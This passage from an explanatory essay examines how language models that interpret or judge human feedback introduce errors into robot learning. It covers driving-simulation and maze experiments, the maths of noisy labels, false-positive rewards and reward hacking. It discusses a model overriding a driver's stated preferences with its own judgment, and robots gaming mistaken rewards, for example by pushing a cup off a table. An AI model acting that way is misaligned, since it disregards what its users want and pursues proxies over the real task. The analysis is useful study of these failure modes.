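| Changes lane twice | −1 | +2 |
| Slows down before a possible collision | +1 | −2 |
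| Speeds up before a possible collision | 0 | +2 |

Cars trained on the ideal rules drove for the full 40 time steps and earned an average reward of 28.5 from the simulator. Cars trained on the aggressive rules lasted 7 steps and earned 5.9, and those trained on a second set of biased rules, for a reckless driver, lasted 3 steps and earned 1.8. The average reward was again 28.5 both when the language model corrected the aggressive feedback and when it gave all the feedback itself.

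The most natural interpretation is that the model is correcting an error. Hardly anyone who enjoys fast driving wants to crash after seven steps. If the person's feedback leads to a crash, it fails by her own standards, and a model that changes the score for a collision is doing what she would have wanted.

The same result can also be described as *replacement of intent*. Nazir and Banerjee write that the rule sets are meant to reflect different human preferences. Almost anyone would call speeding up towards a collision a mistake, but frequent lane changes are a matter of taste, at least when the road is clear. The prompt doesn't define bias or include anything about what the driver wants. If she likes to overtake and the model rates overtaking as unwise, it can mark her score as biased and substitute its own. The car will then learn to drive like everyone else's instead of the way she prefers.

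The experiment can't distinguish fixing a person's mistakes from overriding her preferences, because it measures success by the simulator's reward, which is the same for every driver. The results also don't include how many scores the model changed, or which ones. A better test would use a driver who likes changing lanes but strongly dislikes near misses, and count how often the model changes her scores for each. Correcting a score she gave a near miss by mistake would help her, but changing her scores for lane changes would misread what she meant, even if the car then earned more reward.

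The first reading also calls for caution because the ideal rules, the model's own feedback and the corrected feedback all produced the same average, 28.472. In two harder traffic scenes, the results for the ideal rules and the model's feedback again matched to three decimal places (14.174 and 13.299). Different feedback would normally produce at least slightly different driving, so these cars may all have learned the same simple behaviour whatever the feedback was. Nazir and Banerjee report no result for a car trained without feedback, which would have shown whether the model's scores contributed anything.

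Biased feedback was also not always worse. When the car was trained through a reward model learned from the rules' feedback, the aggressive rules scored 29.4 and the ideal ones 27.6. In a second test, with a simulated two-jointed arm, the reckless rules scored −30.0 and the supposedly unbiased ones −38.2, where closer to zero is better. The language model's own feedback scored −11.6. The language model may therefore be a good judge of whether an arm reaches its target, but the labels "biased" and "unbiased" don't reliably indicate whether feedback helps or hurts.

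A car should sometimes refuse a driver even when it understands exactly what she wants, for instance if she wants to tailgate, but an engineer can state that limit as an explicit rule instead of treating her preference as a bias. The system could still notice when a score looks odd and ask her about it: "You approved of that, but we hit the car in front. Did you mean to approve?"

### Models that play the teacher

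Rules are a crude substitute for a person, and much of the evidence on interpreters also comes from scripts and fixed sentences, such as the six that simulated drivers used in tests of QuickLAP. A language model could take the teacher's role more flexibly. It could read a description of the robot's attempt, object in its own words and answer questions, for much less than a user study costs.

Two papers from 2026 compare simulated users of this kind with real ones. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that they are unreliable stand-ins. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation*, which involved 451 people and 31 simulators, found that the simulated users were too cooperative, which made the systems being tested look better than they did with people. Both papers studied software agents rather than robots, so their figures can't be assumed to hold for a person correcting a robot arm, who is reacting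 to something physical and has less time to choose her words.

The error would probably be in the same direction, though. A cooperative simulated teacher would name the intended object and notice every mistake. A real user might call out "Not there!" without explaining, or say "left" when their left is the robot's right. An interpreter could therefore do well with the simulated teacher and still fail with a real user.

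If the simulated teacher and the interpreter are built on the same model or on similar ones, they may also share assumptions about what "a little lower" means, or about which objects a coffee drinker worries about. The interpreter can then recover the simulated teacher's intent from those shared assumptions, so the test measures how closely the two match rather than how well the interpreter would work with people. Using unrelated models can reduce this risk, but models trained on much the same text may still share many assumptions. A more direct check is to have a few dozen people teach the same tasks and see whether the interpreter makes the same mistakes with them as with the simulated teacher.

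## How misreadings reach the robot's behaviour

Interpreters and substitute judges both give the robot some wrong labels. The harm depends on how many there are and which queries they affect. *Random errors* vary from one query to the next, so a learning algorithm averages them out if it has enough labels. *Systematic errors* recur whenever the circumstances are the same, so the algorithm learns them as if they were facts about what the person wants.

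### Errors that average out

ECLAIR moves its estimate for an action part of the way towards each verdict, which is +1 or −1. Suppose the teacher's true verdict on an action is always y, and the interpreter flips it at random with probability ε. The average label is then

(1 − ε) y + ε (−y) = (1 − 2ε) y

and the estimate settles around this value. A good action ends up near 0.6 with 20% errors and near 0.2 with 40%, instead of at 1. As long as ε is below one half, the sign is right on average, and the robot still prefers good actions to bad ones.

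If the robot learns quickly, its estimate can swing widely around the average. With α at 0.5, each new label counts for as much as all earlier labels combined, so one wrong label turns a positive estimate negative. With α at 0.1 and 20% errors, the estimate typically stays within about 0.18 of 0.6 and rarely changes sign, but it takes more labels to reach that range. To be equally sure of the sign, a robot needs about 13 times as many labels at 40% errors as at 20%.

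Preference labels behave in a similar way. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, had language models compare pairs of states and trained a scoring model on the answers. For one pair, the quantity that training minimises is

loss = −c log P − (1 − c) log(1 − P)

Here c is the share of answers that favour the first state, and P is the probability of favouring it that the two scores imply. The loss is smallest when P equals c, which happens when the first score exceeds the second by ln(c / (1 − c)). If the first state is clearly better and the model errs with probability ε, then c is 1 − ε and the gap between the scores is ln((1 − ε)/ε). The gap is 1.39 at an error rate of 20% and 0.41 at 40%.

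The better state still gets the higher score, but the size of the gap reflects how often the model was wrong, not how much the person cares. Suppose someone wants a cup kept away from the laptop and away from the table's edge, and both preferences are equally clear. If the interpreter gets 40% of the laptop labels and 20% of the edge labels wrong, avoiding the laptop will look less than a third as important as avoiding the edge. Errors that are random within each topic can therefore systematically bias the robot when it trades one preference off against another.

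### Errors that more data confirms

Suppose the interpreter makes no random errors but always swaps "left" and "right" when the robot is in one particular cell, where it faces the teacher. In that cell ε is 1, so the estimates for left and right settle at exactly the wrong values, and more corrections only increase the robot's confidence in them.

Suppose the robot passes through ten cells on its way to the cube and gets one correction in each, and the interpreter always misreads the correction in one particular cell. The interpreter is then right 90% of the time. If the errors were random at that rate, the robot would learn the whole route given enough labels. But because they all fall in the same cell, the robot learns to go left there instead of right. That takes it to a cell where it has correctly learned to go right, so it moves back and forth between the two and never reaches the cube.

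Asking the model again doesn't help, because it gives the same answer in the same circumstances. A systematic error is harmless only if somebody knows about it and can swap the words back. Labels that are wrong half the time carry no information, but labels that are always wrong carry as much as labels that are always right.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a more general version of the one-half limit. They study language models trained to write code, but the mathematics applies to any judge that marks attempts as right or wrong. They define J as the share of correct attempts that the judge approves minus the share of wrong attempts that it approves. If the judge rejects correct attempts and approves wrong ones with the same probability ε, J is 1 − 2ε, which is zero when ε is one half. In their model, wrong attempts die out when J is above zero and take over when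 it is below zero. The size of J affects only how fast this happens. When they added errors to the rewards in a programming task, learning did turn into unlearning at about J = 0.

A judge that approves 60% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones should therefore still teach the task, though slowly. But this prediction assumes that every wrong attempt has the same chance of approval. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, but always approves when the robot holds a toy above the towel instead of putting it down. J, the difference between the two rates, is still high at 0.8, yet the robot gets more reward for holding the toy, which is always approved, than for doing the task, which is approved 90% of the time.

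Errors that depend on the circumstances can also do less harm than random ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) had a small vision-language model compare pictures of a cart balancing a pole. The model got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong, but training still succeeded. Its mistakes were mostly about pictures that looked alike, where picking the wrong one does little harm. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random at the same rate, training failed completely, presumably because there were too few labels to average out so much noise.

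In other experiments, the researchers placed the errors where the reward model was least certain which behaviour was better. A simulated running robot then scored 182 with 30% of its labels wrong, compared with 473 when the same share of errors fell at random. With 40% wrong, the scores were 2 and 309. The robot's algorithm tries to filter out wrong labels, but it was designed for random errors. We therefore can't reliably predict how well a robot will learn from an interpreter's accuracy unless we also know which remarks the interpreter misreads.

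### When the model contradicts itself

Lin and colleagues tried to make use of the inconsistent answers that a language model often gives when it is uncertain. They tested this in three simulated mazes. The agent had to reach a goal in each, and in two of them it first had to fetch keys to open locked doors. A language model read descriptions of two consecutive states and judged whether moving from one to the other was progress. The table gives the share of 1,000 pairs that each model ranked correctly. All four models are now old, so their ranking is only of historical interest.

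| Model | No door | One door | Two doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Mixtral | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Training the scoring model removed some of the errors. In the one-door maze, Llama-3 70B's answers ranked 89% of pairs correctly, and the scores learned from them ranked 97% correctly. For Mixtral, accuracy rose from 65% to 74%. Many of these two models' errors therefore averaged out across similar states. Llama-3 8B's accuracy rose only from 54% to 55%. With one answer per pair from either of the two weakest models, the agent learned neither maze with doors, however the researchers turned the scores into rewards.

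The usual way is to pay the agent the score of whatever state it is in. Lin and colleagues instead paid it the change in score:

r = σ(sₜ) − σ(sₜ₋₁)

Here σ(sₜ) is the score of the current state and σ(sₜ₋₁) is the score of the previous one. If the model contradicts itself half the time about a pair of states, their scores end up equal and the step earns no reward, so the agent learns nothing from it but isn't misled. Over a whole attempt, the rewards add up to the final score minus the first one, so an agent that walks in a circle gains nothing, unlike the virtual dog that could earn a point per lap from its owner's praise. In most tasks, the researchers still had to subtract a small penalty for each step to stop the agent from exploiting the reward.

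Repeating each query makes inconsistency easier to detect. Lin and colleagues made artificial rankings for the two-door maze that were only 60% correct. With one answer per pair, the agent earned almost no reward, but with ten it came close to the best possible result. This is expected, because ten independent answers that are each right 60% of the time produce a wrong majority only about 17% of the time. Querying Mixtral five times per pair also gave better results than querying it once in all four tasks they tried.

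However, the artificial errors were random, which is the condition under which the method works. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025), a thesis that extends the method to several agents learning together, treats inconsistent rankings as an approximation of wrong ones. That approximation fails when errors are systematic. If a model ranks a pair correctly in eight answers out of ten, the right step receives a reward of 1.39. With five correct answers the reward is zero. With only two it is −1.39, and the penalty grows as the model makes the mistake more consistently.

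In a maze with a locked door, for instance, the agent may have to walk away from the goal to fetch the key. A model that always prefers the state closer to the goal would give the same wrong answer every time, and the agent would lose reward for every step towards the key.

Sometimes the error is in the question put to the model, and repeating the question doesn't fix it. Lin and colleagues wanted a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to move forward without falling, but their prompt told the model to compare the robot's speed in two consecutive states. Rewarding changes in score worked slightly better than using the score itself as the reward with GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, but worse with the two weaker models. The researchers suspect that the weaker models encouraged the robot to go ever faster. If so, those models followed the prompt literally, while the stronger ones allowed for what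 the researchers had meant.

The reward formula may have added to the problem. If a state's score rises with speed and the reward is the change in score, the robot gets a reward for accelerating but none for hopping at a steady speed. That would apply to all four models, though, so it can't explain the difference between them.

### Rewards for failure

A judge can fail to reward a success (a false negative) or reward a failure (a false positive). Rad and colleagues' J counts the two equally, but in practice a false positive can do more harm, because the robot seeks reward and so repeats the failure that earned it. After a false negative, the robot keeps exploring.

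Even a small mistaken reward can make a robot better off not finishing its task. Suppose it can finish in ten steps and earn 1 point, or stay where it is indefinitely and receive a mistaken 0.1 at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, finishing is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while staying put is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9), which is 1.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied this in three games where success is rare: *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Minigrid* and *Crafter*. The agents followed a written walkthrough. A vision-language model converted the instruction and what the agent had done into lists of numbers, and the agent earned more reward when the lists were more similar. The table compares two rewards of this kind with a reward for finding unfamiliar situations and with no extra reward. Higher scores are better.

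| Extra reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Minigrid* | *Crafter* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| For novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Model compares the current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Model compares the recent behaviour | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents with the model's rewards did no better than agents without extra reward in all three games, and much worse in two. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the model gave rewards over large parts of the map, even when the agent fell off a cliff. Similarity was also high when Huang and colleagues reversed the order of events, added "do not" to the instruction, or cut the behaviour short. With a reward like this, an agent told to pick up a tool and fix a machine can earn most of its reward by picking up the tool.

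To separate the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues replaced the model with a perfect judge and introduced one kind of error at a time. In one version, they removed the reward from x% of the places that should have one. In the other, they kept all the correct rewards and added a reward of 0.1, which the agent could collect only once per place, to x% of the map. The added rewards reduced the agent's score more, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because x% of the whole map is more places than x% of those that should have a reward. If a map has 200 places and ten of them should have a reward, x = 20 means two missing rewards in the first version and 40 mistaken ones in the second.

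The researchers also argue theoretically that overestimating how close the agent is to its goal raises the upper limit on how badly it can perform, while underestimating does not. A higher limit does not mean the agent will actually perform worse. They acknowledge that their tasks had very sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm of false positives, and that rewarding partial success can sometimes help an agent explore. A missed reward can also be the more serious error, because if the judge never recognises a finished task, the robot gets no reward for finishing it.

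The proposed remedy, BIMI, gives a reward once, when the similarity passes a high threshold, and gives less for instructions that the model very often marks as fulfilled. With the reward based on the current frame, BIMI raised the *Minigrid* score from 12.4 to 37.5 and the *Montezuma's Revenge* score from 0.142 to 0.162, but the *Crafter* score fell from 9.4 to 8.0.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *MARVL* that BIMI has not effectively solved the problem, though their main comparison, on eight simulated robot tasks, doesn't include BIMI. They observed that irrelevant actions often earn small but steady positive scores, which a robot can accumulate instead of making progress. Their system records the scores from the first 10,000 steps, when the robot can do very little, and uses them to set a threshold below which later scores count for almost nothing. This should remove steady mistaken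 rewards, but not a high score for one particular failure.

### Pursuing a slightly wrong reward

A reward model can be accurate on its training data and still lead to high regret. Suppose it learns to score table-clearing from 1,000 recorded attempts and gets only one of them badly wrong. In that attempt, the robot pushed a cup off the table, and the model gave it full marks because the table was clear. When the robot then practises, it finds that pushing things off is the quickest way to full marks and does it every time. Regret depends on what the robot does after training, and training steers it towards whatever the reward model overrates, even if the error was rare in the recorded attempts.

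Labelling the robot's new attempts, as RL-VLM-F does, would catch the problem if the original mistake was random. But if the model always labels the table tidy when a cup is on the floor, it will approve the new attempts as well.

Harm can also build up gradually. Suppose a cleaning robot has an hour, and its owner values a full hour of wiping at 2 points and a full hour of picking up toys at 1, but the interpreter has swapped the two values. The robot starts out idle and changes its schedule in whichever direction raises the learned reward fastest.

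| Schedule | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Idle for the whole hour | 0 | 0 |
| 20 minutes wiping, 40 minutes on toys | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 60 minutes on toys | 2 | 1 |

At first both rewards rise, because either job is better than idling. Once the hour is full, the robot can raise the learned reward only by taking time away from wiping, and the true reward falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the general case geometrically. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides, here a triangle of schedules, and each reward function is a direction across it. Moving in the learned direction can also raise the true reward until the policy reaches a side, but moving further along that side may lower it.

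The robot should therefore stop at some point, but the learned reward doesn't show where. One approach is to keep the robot's behaviour close to that of a *reference policy* that people already find acceptable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on a definition in which a robot is *reward hacking* if pursuing the learned reward earns it less true reward than the reference policy. The cleaning robot earns a true reward of 1, so by this definition it is hacking if its reference is the mixed schedule, which earns 1.33, but not if its reference is idling, which earns 0.

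If the learned and true rewards are correlated over the reference policy's behaviour, penalising the robot for departing from that policy sets a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The weaker the correlation, the closer the robot has to stay to it. The bound can be zero or negative, in which case it doesn't guarantee any improvement. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that, however weak the correlation, the bound is positive in at least one environment, but this doesn't make a positive bound likely in a particular robot's environment. Estimating the correlation requires asking the owner to judge a sample of the robot's behaviour.

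### Wrong assumptions about the teacher

A robot's model of how a person's preferences lead to her behaviour is never exactly right. An interpreter's misreadings make the model worse, because the robot attributes them to the person. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how far a small error in this model can distort the inferred reward. They proved two theorems, one discouraging and the other encouraging.

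The discouraging theorem concerns a robot that has a finite set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any such data and any model of the person, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every situation, but whose true reward weights are so far from those the robot infers that the squared error is more than half the largest the allowed weights permit. The proof constructs a person who behaves unusually at exactly the actions in the data. For example, she might be vastly more likely to steer at precisely 14.2 degrees, the angle the robot happened to record, if she hardly minds puddles. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely in practice.

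The encouraging theorem rules them out with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if making puddles matter more to the driver makes her less likely to take some route, making them matter still more can't bring her back to it. Under this condition,

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the model is from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations she meets, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. With c at 2 and D at 0.05, the typical error in the weights is at most about 0.22. Because the bound is on the *squared* error, the guarantee on the error itself halves only when D falls to a quarter.

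Confident misreadings make D large. Suppose we treat the interpreter's output as the teacher's behaviour. In one cell she says "right", but the interpreter always swaps the words and outputs "left", which the robot's model gives a 1% chance. The term for that cell is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, before weighting by the cell's share of her corrections. If that share is a tenth, D is at least 0.46, and the guarantee on the typical error weakens to 0.68.

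Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in simulated mazes and a moon-landing game, using invented biases and a model of ten real players, who tended to underestimate gravity. The closer the robot's model of the person was to the person's real behaviour, the smaller the error in the inferred reward. The tests used demonstrations rather than spoken corrections, and both theorems concern error in the weights, not regret. The researchers note that some environments amplify tiny differences in reward, so no general bound on regret is possible without knowing where the robot will be used. The car that took the worse route because of an error of 0.1 in one weight is a mild example of this amplification.

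Knowing how a person errs may matter more than knowing how much she errs. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots given the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with robots that assumed she was roughly rational. The wrong assumption hurt the robots' inference far more than the irrationality did. If she looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a small reward nearby, a robot that assumes she has considered both rewards will infer that she doesn't care much about the larger one further away.

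### Similar policies from different labels

Despite worst cases like these, a robot may not need labels that almost always match the person's, as Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) found in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They taught a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run, using preference labels either from people or from a script that always chose the behaviour with the higher coded reward. Each human label was the majority answer from fifty people who judged the same pair of behaviours. The table gives the label match for the first round, when people and the script judged the same pairs. The other columns give scores before and after the last of ten rounds of labelling. A score of 1 equals the performance of a policy trained directly on the coded reward.

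| Task | Label match | People: before, after | Script: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.59, 0.61 | 0.60, 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.56, 0.80 | 0.54, 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 0.40, 0.53 | 0.42, 0.60 |

Before the last round, the policies performed almost equally well on all three tasks, including running, where the labels matched least. This is probably partly because people often declared a tie and the script never did. Each tie counted as a mismatch, although choosing either side of a near-tie does little harm, as with the similar pictures of the balancing pole. After the first round, the human labels produced better policies than the script's, and Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the ties.

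The policies diverged once the labelling stopped. Metcalf and colleagues think people could no longer guide the figure well when its behaviour was already close to the target. Disagreement among the labellers would not have revealed this, because they agreed more in the last round than in the first. Training only on the pairs they agreed on most didn't help much. After one round, a walking policy trained this way scored 0.56, compared with 0.87 for one trained on randomly chosen pairs. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues suggest keeping only labels that most language models agree on, which could lower performance in a similar way if it leaves mainly the easy cases.

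The experiment can't show whether the people got what they wanted, because the scores come from the coded reward and nobody asked the labellers which final policy they preferred. The "walk" they taught was a run, with both feet off the ground at once. If they were happy with it, some of the gap in the table is a difference in taste rather than regret. The results show that a low match rate *can* be harmless, but neither source of labels was a language model, so they don't establish whether a language model's mismatches would be harmless too.

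### Repair by the teacher

A teacher who is still watching the robot can correct some of the resulting errors. She is most likely to do so when an error shows immediately and she can tell what caused it, as when the robot turns left after she said "right". If the robot takes a needless detour around a metal tray, she may not realise that anything needs correcting.

Even when she notices, her correction may go through the same faulty interpreter. Suppose ECLAIR's interpreter swaps left and right in one cell, and the robot goes left. She says "No, you should have gone right!" The interpreter reads the "no" correctly but reads "right" as "left". With α at 0.5, the "no" moves the estimate for left halfway to −1, and the misread correction then moves it halfway to +1. If she repeats this after every attempt, the estimate for left settles at about 0.33 while right stays at zero, so the robot keeps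 going left. If she said only "No!", the estimate for left would fall below zero after one remark, and the robot would try something else. She could also avoid the swapped words by saying "towards the cube".

A low α protects the robot from random errors but also slows its recovery from misreadings. If a run of misreadings has lowered the estimate for a good action to −1, two correct labels make it positive again with α at 0.5, but it takes seven with α at 0.1.

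Teachers change what they say as the robot changes. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that whether people approve of a decision depends partly on how the learner currently behaves. Someone might praise a beginner for moving roughly towards the cube and later say "no" to the same movement, because by then the robot usually goes straight there. Averaging the two remarks would cancel them out, even if the interpreter got each one right. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH for feedback that shifts in this way and used it to teach a physical robot several behaviours.

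She may also adapt to the interpreter. If she discovers that saying "left" makes the robot go right, she can get the cube delivered by saying the opposite of what she means. The robot then behaves correctly, but a new interpreter trained on her sessions will learn that "left" means right. The robot will also go the wrong way for her once an engineer fixes the original fault.

Finally, she may stop correcting the robot because she thinks it has learned. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), simulated teachers greatly overestimated how well the robot was doing when it gave them no feedback, but could track its progress accurately in most conditions when it did. Real people may also stop because correcting the robot doesn't seem to work. In both cases the corrections stop, as they did in the later episodes with ECLAIR, when the robot really had learned the route. A robot that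 takes her silence for approval can't tell these situations apart, but it could show her what it plans to do next time and ask whether she would change anything.
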